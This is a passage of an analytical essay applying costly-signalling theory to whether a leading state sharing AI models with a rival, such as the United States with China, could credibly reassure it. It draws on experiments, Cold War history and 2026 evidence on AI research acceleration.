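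*Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2026), a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, finds a similar pattern in a longer-running conflict. In each period, an older member of one group meets a younger member of another, and the older one can pay to send a private message of reassurance. Normal groups prefer peace if they expect it from the other side. Bad groups always choose conflict, but they can send the message too. If the message costs too much, nobody sends it. If it costs too little, bad senders imitate normal ones and the message no longer reassures. At costs in between, bad senders imitate just often enough to leave the receiver undecided, and the receiver responds peacefully less often as the cost falls.

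This general pattern is more reliable than the paper's results for the messages that require the least sacrifice. Even a normal sender chooses conflict after sending one of these messages, so a receiver who understood that would never respond peacefully. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov also do not show that bad senders would want to imitate normal senders as often as their solution requires. Slantchev's simpler example has neither problem.

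The rival can also influence who shares by how generously it responds. *Trust, Cooperation, and the Tradeoffs of Reciprocity* describes the dilemma. A state that readily repays cooperation will receive more of it, but some will come from hostile states that want the repayment. If it repays less, cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions, but the state loses the short-term benefits of cooperating with hostile states.

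If the rival in the worked example halves its response, being believed is worth 6 to a security-seeker and 10 to a hegemony-seeker. The hegemony-seeker then shares only if T is below 2.5 months, and the security-seeker only if T is below 6 months. Both types would have made the four-month gift for the full reward, but now only security-seekers make it. In principle, a rival could therefore keep gifts informative despite fast leakage by offering less in return for each one.

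The rival would struggle to keep its response limited after receiving the gift. Once it learned that the sharer was a security-seeker, it would have good reason to trust the sharer fully. A hegemony-seeker that foresaw this would also share to get the full reward, so the rival would again learn little from the gift. The rival would need some way to limit its response in advance, such as a written agreement that traded each capability for a specific concession.

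### Why the cost must differ between the two types

The gift can separate the types only because a month of exclusive possession is worth more to the hegemony-seeker than to the other type. If both types gave up the same value by sharing, the gift would be what economists call *money burning*, a distinction Kartik draws in *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*.

Patell and Guest treat sunk costs in this way when they argue that such costs cannot reassure a rival that fears a decisive advantage. Suppose a signal would prevent a war that would cost the sender 10, and domination is worth 20 to an aggressive sender. A restrained sender would accept a cost of up to 10 to send the signal and an aggressive one up to 30, so the aggressive sender would accept any cost that the restrained one would.

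The same thing happens in the worked example if a month is worth 1 to both types. The security-seeker then shares if T is below 12 months, and the hegemony-seeker shares if T is below 20. If T is between 12 and 20 months, only the hegemony-seeker shares, so a generous gift would be a reason for alarm.

A gift can reassure only if the two types differ more in what they lose by sharing than in what they gain by being believed. In the example, a month is worth four times as much to the hegemony-seeker as to the security-seeker, while being believed is worth about 1.7 times as much. If a month were worth 1.5 times as much instead, the hegemony-seeker would share whenever T was below about 13 months. It would then make every gift that a security-seeker would make, so no value of T would separate the two.

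A larger reward has the same effect. If being believed were worth 48 or more to the hegemony-seeker, it would share any capability with a time to arrival below 12 months, just as a security-seeker would. Patell and Guest worry about such a reward, since a state close to a decisive advantage might value a few quiet months almost without limit. If the reward is that large, sharing can reassure the rival only if it also greatly reduces the hegemony-seeker's chance of domination.

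### Whose forecast counts?

So far we have assumed that everyone knows T. In reality the sharer has to forecast it, and that forecast determines what it believes it is giving up. If the sharer thinks 2 months and 10 months are equally likely, and every month is worth the same to it, it will act as if T were 6 months.

A forecast can be far from the eventual lag, as it was for Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive expected others to need six to twelve months to match it, but GLM-5.3 arrived about four months after the announcement. If the US government had believed the public forecast and shared Mythos with China in April, it would have expected to give up at least six months of advantage. With the values in the example, a hegemony-seeker would have refused to do that, so the gift would have been good evidence of the government's intentions. Someone who later looked only at the four-month lag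 would wrongly conclude that the government had given up too little for the gift to be informative.

The rival therefore needs to know whether the sharer, when it made the offer, expected the capability to leak soon. The rival can't reliably infer this from its own progress, because the sharer may not know about that progress, especially if it involved theft.

A gift that is worthless to the rival can still be fully convincing if the sharer believes it is valuable. Suppose the rival's spies have already copied the model and the sharer has not noticed. The true time to arrival is zero, and the gift contains nothing new to the rival. But the sharer still expects a lead of 7 months, and a hegemony-seeker with that expectation would have kept the model. If the rival is confident that the sharer doesn't know about the theft, it should conclude that the sharer is a security-seeker.

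A sharer may also make the opposite mistake and expect its rival to catch up in 2 months when the rival is actually 9 months behind. The gift would then help the rival a great deal, but the rival would learn little about the sharer, because a hegemony-seeker with the same forecast would have made the same gift. A rival that boasts about its progress may therefore impress its own public and foreign customers, but it also makes any later gift less informative by persuading the sharer that it has little to lose by sharing.

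Theft helps a hegemony-seeker that discovers it and keeps quiet. Suppose the hegemony-seeker finds that intruders have taken the weights and expects the rival to be using them within a month. It then offers the model as though it were giving up 7 months. A rival that believes this thinks a hegemony-seeker would lose 28 by sharing, more than the 20 it would gain from being trusted. In fact, the hegemony-seeker gains the 20 and loses only 4, because the rival would have had the model within a month anyway.

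Yoder describes a similar deception. Hostile states have a reason to present their cooperation as evidence about the issues that matter most to the other side, even when it concerns something minor. The receiver often cannot tell which issue the cooperation concerns, so it does not know how much the act reveals about the sender's wider aims. With the stolen model, the rival can see what it has received but not how much the sharer thought it was giving up.

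A careful rival would allow for the chance that the sharer knows of a breach. Suppose a hegemony-seeker shares only if it knows of one, while a security-seeker shares regardless. The rival's trust after the gift then depends on how likely it thinks the sharer is to know of a breach.

| Probability that the sharer knows of a breach | Rival's trust after the gift (prior trust 0.40) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
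| 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 0.25 | 0.73 |
| 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.40 |

At 0.50 the result is the same as when hegemony-seekers imitate half the time, because half of them share in both cases. The rival does not need proof that this sharer knew of a breach to doubt the gift, since a fair chance that it knew is enough to remove much of the gift's value as evidence.

Slantchev gives an everyday case in which a private forecast makes a signal work. A carmaker that knows its car is sound can afford to offer a ten-year warranty because it expects few repairs, while the maker of an unreliable car cannot. The buyer wants to know how long the car will last, and can infer the maker's forecast from the warranty. The rival, however, wants to know the sharer's aims, and the sharer's private forecast makes those harder to infer from a gift. The sharer may be peaceful, or it may only expect to lose its lead soon.

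The sharer can reduce this doubt by offering a new capability as soon as it has one, before anyone has had much time to steal or copy it. Published estimates of the lag between open and closed models also help a little, since a sharer could hardly claim to expect a two-year lead when every recent estimate is in months. But these estimates do not reveal undisclosed thefts, and even an honest sharer has good reasons to keep evidence of a breach secret. Showing a rival's intelligence service what the sharer's investigators have found would teach that service how to avoid detection next time.

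An honest sharer also runs a risk it cannot fully control. If the stolen weights appear online a month after its gift, the rival may suspect that the sharer knew they would. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's model suggests that such an episode could do lasting damage. In one possible outcome of the model, a reassuring message becomes public, conflict follows anyway, later receivers stop believing such messages, and the two groups remain in conflict permanently. A security-seeker therefore has a reason to check for breaches before it presents a gift as a sacrifice.

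### What the objection takes for granted

Expected leakage makes a gift uninformative, or nearly so, when the sharer expects the rival to catch up so soon that even a hegemony-seeker would prefer the rival's trust to the remaining months of its lead. The gift then raises the rival's trust only slightly or not at all. The threshold depends on how much a hegemony-seeker would gain from a month of exclusive possession and from being believed, and nobody has measured either. Published figures on how long rivals take to catch up are therefore not enough by themselves to show that a gift would be uninformative.

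The worked example also assumes that the sharer's aims stay fixed. Patell and Guest point out that a state's leaders can be replaced or change their minds, so a rival that correctly identifies a security-seeker today may face a hegemony-seeker later. In their model, a rival that is certain of the sharer's present aims still attacks if the probability of such a change is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 10 from war and 100 from domination, it would attack if the chance of a change were above 10%. This limits how much any single gift can reassure a rival, even if the sharer gives up a great deal to make it.

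The example makes other assumptions that may make the objection look stronger than it is. It treats every month of a lead as equally valuable. It also assumes that a gift contains no more than the rival would have obtained by waiting, and that the sharer loses only exclusive possession. If any of these assumptions is wrong, a hegemony-seeker could lose far more than 16 by giving up four months.

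## Do people discount cooperation that costs little?

In theory, a rival should give little credit for a gift that even a hegemony-seeker could easily make. Yoder and Haynes tested whether people reason this way by having students play Kydd's two-round game for money. Costlier cooperation won more trust, as Kydd's model predicts. But the players cooperated far less than it predicts, especially when they had little reason to trust each other at the start.

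### The laboratory test

The experiment had 321 subjects, almost all undergraduates, and produced 8,046 observations over 18 sessions at Purdue University. In each game, a computer paired two players at random and privately told each player whether they had the payoffs of a security-seeker or a hegemony-seeker. Both players knew the probability that the other was a security-seeker, which was one third, one half or two thirds.

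The second-round payoffs ranked the outcomes in the same order as Kydd's game. Players earned $1 for their favourite outcome, 67 cents for their second choice, 33 cents if both defected and nothing if their partner exploited them. The first round used the same amounts multiplied by 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 or 2. Between the rounds, players saw what their partner had done, guessed the partner's type for a 50-cent prize and stated how confident they were.

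Yoder and Haynes chose conditions that favoured cooperation, reasoning that a theory should at least pass an easy test. According to the model, security-seekers should have cooperated in the first round under 17 of the 18 combinations of stakes and trust. Under 14 of them, two security-seekers should always have cooperated in the second round.

Security-seekers made fewer than 60% of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85% at the highest. If the three levels of trust came up equally often, half of all players were security-seekers. In that case, a hegemony-seeker was at least two-thirds as likely as a security-seeker to cooperate at the lowest stakes, but only about a fifth as likely at the highest. Cooperation at the lowest stakes was therefore only weak evidence that a player was a security-seeker.

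People do discount cooperation when little is at stake, at least when they can see how little. A partner's cooperation raised players' trust more when the stakes were higher, and security-seekers were then more likely to cooperate in the second round.

Participants had some reason not to dismiss cooperation completely. When trust is high, the model predicts that every hegemony-seeker will cooperate in the first round unless that round matters more than the second. In the laboratory, many did not, so cooperation was still somewhat informative even where, in theory, it should reveal nothing.

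Slightly raising the stakes, from 0.2 to 0.4, also made hegemony-seekers cooperate much less often, while security-seekers cooperated about as often as before. If states behaved similarly, a sharer could make its offer noticeably more convincing by sharing a capability somewhat earlier, without deterring security-seekers.

The model did much worse at predicting how often two security-seekers would end up cooperating. They did so most often at middling stakes, as Kydd expected, but the rate peaked at just over 40%, when the first round mattered 0.6 times as much as the second. With high initial trust, the peak was 54%. With low trust, pairs of security-seekers failed to cooperate 60% to 80% of the time even at middling stakes.

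Many players were too pessimistic. Security-seekers defected in the first round 43.4% of the time in conditions where cooperating would have been the better choice. With high trust and first-round stakes of 0.6, for instance, a security-seeker could expect to earn 91 cents by cooperating first and 65 cents by defecting. The defectors guessed their partner's type correctly 65% of the time, compared with 79% for those who cooperated. Yoder and Haynes conclude that assuming the worst is not rational, but that some people do it anyway.

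### What students can show about governments

Yoder and Haynes argue that if policymakers reason more carefully than students, they should follow the model more closely. The finding that costlier signals win more trust should then hold for governments too, and governments might cooperate more often than the students did. But the students may have reasoned carefully as well. Yoder and Haynes describe them as majors in a highly ranked economics programme. Most seemed to understand the game, and their behaviour did not change as a session went on.

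The setting differs from world politics in ways that matter more for AI sharing. The players knew exactly how much the first round was worth, but a rival has to guess how soon the sharer expected a capability to leak. Governments may therefore be worse than students at judging how much the other side gave up by cooperating. The players also knew the true probability that their partner was a security-seeker, and each new game paired them with someone at random. A government forms its own estimate from years of dealing with the same rival, and its officials may be reluctant to revise that estimate.

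Governments also decide in groups. In a large experiment, Kertzer and co-authors found that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolved than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when given new information. Resolve is the willingness to fight over a dispute, which differs from having hostile aims. But if groups are just as slow to change their minds about aims, a committee of officials would learn less from a gift than a student did from a partner's first move.

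### Who believes a conciliatory gesture?

Survey experiments can include people's real attitudes towards foreign countries, which the laboratory game left out. *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) reports two survey experiments with members of the American public about the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. Costly signals were most reassuring to the people who needed the least reassurance. The signals therefore pushed opinions further apart, whereas Bayes' rule implies that people who see the same strong evidence should gradually come to agree.

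Americans also give hostile acts more weight than friendly ones. In *Quick on the Draw* (Kim, 2022), a survey experiment with a representative sample, respondents saw credible evidence of hostility when a foreign country mobilised a small part of its army, but did not see it as conciliatory when the country withdrew even a large part. If Chinese officials judge the same way, one new export restriction could undo the effect of a generous gift.

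Another pair of experiments tested whether people respond more to how much a leader gives up or to the leader's reputation. In spring 2021, 4,575 American adults read about a future rivalry with Russia in the Arctic. The Russian leader, whom the text described as either a hawk or a dove, announced that he was closing some of Russia's bases there. They then said whether the United States should close some of its own. The United States began with nine bases to Russia's seven in one experiment, and seven to Russia's nine in the other.

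| Stronger side at the start | Bases Russia closes | Support for closing US bases | Extra support if the Russian leader is a dove |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 of 7 | 37% | 16 points |
| United States | 5 of 7 | 45% | 12 points |
| Russia | 1 of 9 | 18% | Under 3 points |
| Russia | 7 of 9 | 44% | 6 points |

When the United States was already stronger, the Russian leader's reputation mattered more than how many bases he closed. Closing five bases instead of one added only 8 points of support, half of what a dovish reputation added when he closed just one. When Russia was stronger, the larger closure, of seven bases, added 26 points. But it also left Russia weaker than the United States in the region, so respondents may have felt safer whatever they thought of the leader's motives.

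A bigger gesture did little to make up for a bad reputation. When the United States was stronger and Russia closed one base, respondents were 31 points more likely to believe that a dove wanted peace than that a hawk did. When Russia closed five bases, the gap was still 28 points. So a sharer whose rival sees it as aggressive might give away far more than a trusted one and still seem less sincere.

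All of these surveys asked Americans about foreign gestures. If the United States shares a capability with China, Chinese officials will judge the gesture, and they may react differently.

### Gorbachev's concessions

Kydd tested his theory on the end of the Cold War. *Do States Play Signaling Games?* (Walsh, 2007) describes how he followed the opinions of American politicians, analysts and newspaper editorials as Gorbachev changed Soviet policy. Gorbachev's early offers had little effect on these opinions. In 1985, for example, he proposed to stop nuclear testing and the deployment of intermediate-range missiles, which involved little risk for the Soviet Union.

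According to Kydd, four later steps did win over Americans, from the liberal left to conservatives such as President Reagan and his secretary of state, George Shultz. Gorbachev accepted the "zero option", under which both sides would give up their intermediate-range missiles, and withdrew Soviet troops from Afghanistan. He also cut conventional forces without requiring the West to do the same, and let anti-communist revolutions succeed in Eastern Europe.

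Sceptics replied that the Soviet Union was too weak economically to keep competing, so it would have retreated whatever its aims. Brookings' *The Treaty on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces* (2016) connects Gorbachev's search for better relations with his wish to reform the Soviet system. The sceptics' argument resembles the objection to sharing an AI capability that will soon leak.

Soviet weakness explains some of the concessions better than others. Leaving Afghanistan ended an expensive war, so even a hostile Soviet Union might have done it. But the National Security Archive (2019) notes that Moscow also agreed to eliminate its SS-23 missiles, which it had only just deployed. It had already paid for them, so giving them up saved little money. In return, though, Gorbachev hoped to conclude a treaty before Reagan left office that would halve both sides' long-range nuclear arms, and a hostile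 leader might have wanted that too.

Sceptics have the most trouble explaining Moscow's concessions in Eastern Europe. A hostile state that only needed time to recover would have preferred concessions it could reverse later, and Moscow could not easily have regained its allies once their governments had fallen. Sharing a single AI model is easier to reverse, like giving up missiles, because the sharer can soon regain its lead with a better model.

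Kydd's evidence has another weakness. Gorbachev took the steps that required more sacrifice later, when Americans had known him for longer, so familiarity could explain part of the rise in trust. Greiner, in *The INF Treaty in Perspective*, credits the 1987 missile treaty to the trust that Reagan and Gorbachev developed after a rough start. The concessions may have created that trust, or they may have persuaded Americans only because some trust already existed.

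Bowen (2021), in *Getting Your Message Across*, argues that cost alone cannot explain which Soviet signals American policymakers believed. Three of the nine signals he studied were troop reductions, a standard example of a sunk cost. He finds that policymakers misjudged the 1956 reduction but assessed those of 1960 and 1988 correctly. In his account, policymakers look for political risk, and they believe a foreign leader who endangers his own position by acting against the military or other powerful groups at home.

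Sharing a model can hurt a leader politically even when it does little harm to the state. An American president who gave China a leading model would probably face anger at home, even if China was about to match it. But a president who sought hegemony would face that anger too. The political risk would be good evidence of peaceful aims only if a president who sought hegemony had more to lose than one with peaceful aims, for example by depending more on voters who want to dominate China.

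Changing a rival's mind does not guarantee a generous response either, because the rival's leaders may believe a signal but disagree about how to respond. Walsh points out that the United States helped to reassure Moscow by agreeing to restructure NATO but offered little economic aid, which arguably mattered more to the Soviet Union. Democrats in Congress wanted to give more, but President George H. W. Bush preferred smaller concessions and could block their plans.

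### Three barriers between the United States and China

Yoder identifies three reasons why reassurance is harder than models such as Kydd's suggest, and all three affect the United States and China.

When power is shifting, a state's present behaviour is a poor guide to its future behaviour. A rising state often has to cooperate while others are still strong enough to punish it, whatever it plans to do later. In the early 2000s, China mostly worked within American-led institutions. Some American observers pointed out that a hostile China would have done the same to avoid containment while its economy grew. The United States remained uncertain about China's intentions and began to hedge.

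Gorbachev had an easier task in this respect because the Soviet Union was declining. Yoder notes that other states worry less about a declining state's future aims because it will be less able to harm them. A state that leads in AI and may pull further ahead resembles a rising power, even if it is already the strongest. As long as China can retaliate, it cannot tell whether the United States shares a model out of goodwill or because it is not yet powerful enough to ignore China's views.

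Honest states may also find reassurance too risky. Voters who distrust a rival are less likely to punish a leader for breaking a promise to it than for backing down from a threat. A leader who wants to reassure the rival therefore often has to make a real concession instead of a promise, which can leave the country more vulnerable to the rival or to third parties.

Finally, the receiver may not know which of the sender's goals a signal reflects. China may want the South China Sea for its natural resources, military power, control of shipping or national identity. Some of these motives would worry the United States far more than others, so China has a reason to emphasise the harmless ones. If the United States gave China a hacking model, the gift might show only that it wants Chinese companies to fix software that Americans also use, and not how it would use a much larger lead in AI.

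Yoder suggests that the receiver could take limited precautions whatever the sender does. A hostile sender would then gain less by pretending to be friendly. For example, China could accept a shared model while continuing to build its own defences.

### Distrust in autumn 2026

Before Xi Jinping's visit to the United States in September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the two countries could settle an AI agreement in a one-page document. But according to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026), their governments had held no official talks on AI since 2024. Trump and Xi had agreed in May to restart the talks, and American officials wanted at least one round before the visit. After many delays, the two sides instead added AI to a meeting about trade and other issues. Axios reported after the visit that the United States had announced a dialogue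 on AI and a channel for AI incidents, so the distrust did not prevent all cooperation.

Each side's public statements gave the other reason for suspicion. *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Trump as saying that the United States was "leading China in AI" and that he wanted to keep it that way. The Chinese experts in the article accuse Washington of treating AI as a contest with a single winner. Trump's statement would give Chinese officials little reason to assume that the United States is a security-seeker, although a security-seeker might also want to keep its lead.

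### Cost or prior trust?

Nobody has measured how likely Chinese leaders think it is that the United States is a security-seeker, but Bayes' rule can show how much that prior belief matters. The table below applies the cheapest and costliest laboratory signals to different levels of prior trust. It assumes that a hegemony-seeker is two-thirds as likely as a security-seeker to cooperate when the signal is cheapest, and about a fifth as likely (0.18) when it is costliest. The numbers illustrate the reasoning and do not predict how China would respond.

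| Prior trust | Trust after the cheapest signal | Trust after the costliest signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.79 |

A rival that starts with trust of 0.10 and receives the most costly signal still ends up less trusting than one that starts at 0.40 and receives the least costly. The table assumes that people update their beliefs correctly. Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun's results suggest that distrustful people would update their beliefs even less than the table assumes, which would make prior trust even more important.

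A signal's low cost is the main obstacle when a rival is nearly ready to trust the sharer. If the rival would lower its guard once its trust reached 0.50, and its trust starts at 0.25, the costly signal is enough but the cheap one is not. If its trust starts at 0.10, neither is enough. The delays before Xi's visit and the hostile statements on both sides suggest that the United States and China are closer to the 0.10 case. Low prior trust is probably the main obstacle for them, and making a single gift more costly would not remove it. A second signal as costly as the first could raise trust from 0.39 to 0.78, but only if a hegemony-seeker that had imitated the first signal were no more likely to imitate the second than it had been to imitate the first.

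## Is a head start of a few months worth enough to matter?

In the worked example, a hegemony-seeker would make the four-month gift because it would lose only 16 (four months at a value of 4 per month) and gain 20 from being trusted. Leakage determines the number of months, but the value of each month depends on what the state could do in it. A hegemony-seeker that planned to use its lead in the coming weeks would be reluctant to give up even a short one.

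Suppose AI becomes more powerful, so the value of a month of exclusive possession rises by the same proportion for both types. Being believed is still worth 12 to the security-seeker and 20 to the hegemony-seeker. These numbers are invented, as before.

| Value of a month compared with before | Cost of a four-month gift to a security-seeker (reward 12) | Cost to a hegemony-seeker (reward 20) | Who would share? |
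|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 4 | 16 | Both |
| 1.5 times | 6 | 24 | Only the security-seeker |
| 2 times | 8 | 32 | Only the security-seeker |
| 3.5 times | 14 | 56 | Neither |

The hegemony-seeker stops sharing when a month's head start is worth more than 1.25 times its original value, since 1.25 × 16 is 20. The security-seeker stops when it is worth more than 3 times its original value, since 3 × 4 is 12. Between these limits only the security-seeker shares, so the gift distinguishes the two types even though the capability would still leak in four months.

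However, more powerful AI may also increase the rewards, because a distrustful rival could do more damage, which would make its trust more valuable. If the rewards grew as fast as the value of a month, the rival would learn no more from the four-month gift than before. If a month became twice as valuable, the gift would separate the types only if the hegemony-seeker's reward grew by less than 60%.

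### How fast is AI improving?

The closest available evidence on what a month is worth is how much AI improves in one. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, Pachocki gives OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, which measures how poorly a model predicts unfamiliar text after the first stage of its training. The research organisation METR found that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*).

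Models did not start gaining useful abilities seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later stages of training. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers have also noted that two general capability indexes show no matching break. To explain the mismatch, they suggest that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

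The faster fall in loss may not last either. In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) thinks OpenAI was catching up after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research and spare computing power within a few months, which it could not do again soon.

METR's study of Anthropic offers more direct evidence on the value of a lead. Between August and October 2026, its researchers examined internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the current speed-up to help from AI. METR's estimate of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included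 other companies' models.

A separate calculation by Kwa (2026), in METR's *Notes*, was based on Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before they used AI. Kwa argued that, under standard economic assumptions, this meant coding agents had more than doubled what each researcher could achieve.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a thread that continued into 2026, proposes a different explanation for Anthropic's doubling. OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic may have made the same jump a year later. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) supports part of this account. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and linked the acceleration to reasoning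 models. If nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic's speedup was a one-time gain, and there is no particular reason to expect its progress to keep accelerating.

Alternatively, better models may speed up research, which produces better models sooner. Anthropic said in its stock market filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the fastest pace sustained before AI contributed much. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks the company has already crossed it. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the report's findings count against the view that extra research labour barely helps without faster growth in computing power, but that a shortage of computing power could still limit the speed-up to several times today's pace.

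Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Its similarity to the range of 1.25 to 3 in which the four-month gift separates the types is a coincidence. The limits of the second range come from the example's invented values, and a state does not necessarily gain twice as much from a lead when AI is improving twice as fast.

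### Does faster progress make a lead more valuable?

Faster AI progress may not increase the sharer's loss if the rival speeds up too. Suppose both countries begin to improve their models twice as fast and the rival stays the same distance behind in ability. The rival then needs two months instead of four to reach the sharer's present level. Each month covers twice as much progress, so a month's lead is worth 8 instead of 4 to a hegemony-seeker. The total loss is still 16, because 2 × 8 equals 4 × 4. The loss grows only if T, the time the rival needs to reach that level, shrinks by a smaller factor than the pace increases. Epoch AI's estimates of the average lag rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, so the followers had not sped up enough by then to offset the leaders' faster progress.

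A model that speeds up AI research is also worth more than its immediate uses, because whoever has it will build the next model sooner. Suppose such a model doubles the pace of research and would leak in four months. If the sharer keeps it, the sharer makes eight months of ordinary progress before the leak while the rival makes four. If the sharer gives it away at once and the rival can use it equally well, both make eight. By sharing, the sharer therefore also gives up a lead of four months' ordinary progress towards the next model, which the objection's count of months leaves out.

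AI companies behave as if such knowledge were valuable. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". But a company protects its lead for profit, so the redactions do not show how much more a hegemony-seeking government would value that lead than a peaceful one would.

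### Sharing at once or just before a leak

A sharer can reduce its sacrifice by waiting. Suppose a new capability would take the rival seven months to match. In the worked example, a hegemony-seeker that shared it immediately would lose 28 and gain only 20. If it kept the capability for three months first, it would give up only the remaining four months of its lead. Its loss would fall to 16, and sharing would become worthwhile. The rival should therefore ask how long the sharer had the model before offering it. With Claude Mythos, waiting from February to mid-July 2026 would have cut the sacrifice from about six months of lead to one.

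The last months of a lead may also be worth less than the first. A state that is the only one with a powerful hacking model can exploit flaws that nobody has patched. As other developers release nearly equal models and software companies fix the flaws, the model becomes less useful for attack, even if the rival still lacks it. Sharing the model just before it leaks would then give up only a few months of lead that had little value.

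A security-seeker may delay for good reasons, such as needing time to test a dangerous model or win political approval for sharing it. But a hegemony-seeker would give the same reasons, so a rival that cannot check them has to treat late sharing as weaker evidence of good intentions.

The Soviet Union was told about the atomic bomb late, despite a proposal to tell it earlier. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who was advising the Manhattan Project, urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviets about the bomb before using it, but not to hand over the design. He hoped that an early approach would build enough confidence for the three countries to agree on controls, and feared an arms race if Moscow learned of the weapon only after its use. Churchill rejected the idea in May. Roosevelt seemed more sympathetic in August, but in September the two leaders agreed to keep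 the secret and to make sure that Bohr did not leak it to the Russians.

The late disclosure came at the Potsdam conference on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first successful test. President Harry Truman casually told Joseph Stalin that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force, without saying that it was atomic. Stalin showed little interest. Soviet spies had been reporting on the project for years, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs had already described the plutonium bomb to the Soviets. Marshal Georgy Zhukov recalled that Stalin then spoke of getting Soviet scientists to work faster. Thirteen days after the conversation, the United States dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima.

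Truman's remark was poor evidence of good intentions. He gave up less than two weeks of secrecy and no technical information, and a president with any aims could have done the same. Stalin also knew more than Truman told him, so he could see how much Truman was still holding back. A sharer that offers an AI model after the rival has stolen it also risks showing that it is holding back, if the offer leaves out something the rival knows exists.

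Bohr's plan would have required a larger sacrifice, because Roosevelt and Churchill would have given up more than a year of secrecy. Moscow already knew about the project, but it could still have learned something from their willingness to reveal it if it thought Roosevelt and Churchill believed the secret was safe. Nobody can say whether this would have worked. Stalin might have distrusted an announcement that left the Americans with the only bomb, and the Soviet Union did not test its own until August 1949. The opportunity Bohr had seen was gone by September 1945, when Secretary of War Henry Stimson proposed a direct approach to Moscow.

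### How patient is the sharer?

A hegemony-seeker that shares gives up its lead now and benefits from the rival's trust later, so its willingness to share depends on its patience. Haynes (2019), in *A Question of Costliness*, modelled reassurance when the receiver does not know whether the sender's goals are compatible with its own or how far ahead the sender looks (the sender's *time horizon*). Without knowing the time horizon, the receiver cannot easily tell how much the sender sacrificed by sending a signal.

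In the four-month example, a hegemony-seeker loses 16 by sharing and would later gain 20 from being trusted. If it values later benefits at 90% of immediate ones, that gain is worth 18 now, so it shares. If it values them at only 70%, the gain is worth 14 and it refuses. A security-seeker that also values later benefits at 70% still shares, because its gain is worth 8.4 now and it loses only 4. Sharing is therefore good evidence that an impatient government seeks security, but poor evidence that a patient one does.

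Haynes finds that shorter time horizons can make signals more credible, but under other conditions they encourage states to hedge, which makes it harder for a benign state to show its intentions. He also finds that uncertainty about both goals and time horizons can let states cooperate under a wider range of conditions than uncertainty about goals alone.

Germany before the First World War shows that a patient state can behave in a friendly way for years without revealing its aims. From 1890, Kaiser Wilhelm II wanted colonies and a fleet that could challenge Britain's, but his government hid these ambitions and stayed on good terms with Britain until 1897. It then began to pursue them openly, although a war in South Africa was about to weaken Britain and Germany could have gained by waiting longer. Haynes argues that the rise of the Social Democratic Party pushed Wilhelm to seek quick successes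 abroad.

Rapid AI progress could make a hegemony-seeker more or less patient. If it expects a decisive lead within a year, it has a strong reason to keep its rival calm until then. If its leaders need a visible success before an election, or expect others to overtake them, they may be unwilling to give up even a few months' head start. A rival would have to judge which pressure was stronger, and its intelligence services may know little about either.

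### One gift or every new model?

After sharing one model, the sharer is ahead again as soon as it finishes the next. If it instead promises to share each new model at once, it gives up that lead too. Suppose the sharer produces a new model every four months and the rival would take four months to match each one. Sharing two models gives up eight months of lead, a loss of 8 for a security-seeker and 32 for a hegemony-seeker. With rewards of 12 and 20 respectively, both would share one model, but only the security-seeker would share two.

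A much longer commitment would deter the security-seeker too. It would lose 16 by sharing four models in a row, more than the 12 it gains from being believed. It would make that promise only if trust kept bringing new benefits, for example if the rival limited its own weapons for as long as the deliveries continued.

The promise also has to be believable. If the rival lowers its guard after the first delivery, a hegemony-seeker can collect its reward of 20 for a loss of 16 and never deliver the second model. The rival can avoid this by waiting for both models before it responds. A hegemony-seeker that foresees this will not share even the first model, because delivering both would lose it 32, more than the reward. The rival may find it hard to wait, though, since the first delivery would give it a reason to trust the sharer.

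Two American competitors, OpenAI and Anthropic, recently exchanged information in small steps. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures gave competitors a clearer picture of its position, but judged shared safety measures more urgent. Twelve days later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, "responding in kind". Neither company had to reveal much before seeing how the other would react. But a loss curve shows competitors how well a company's training is going, not how to match it, so a government that shared whole models would give up far more.

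### Would a hegemony-seeker pay any price?

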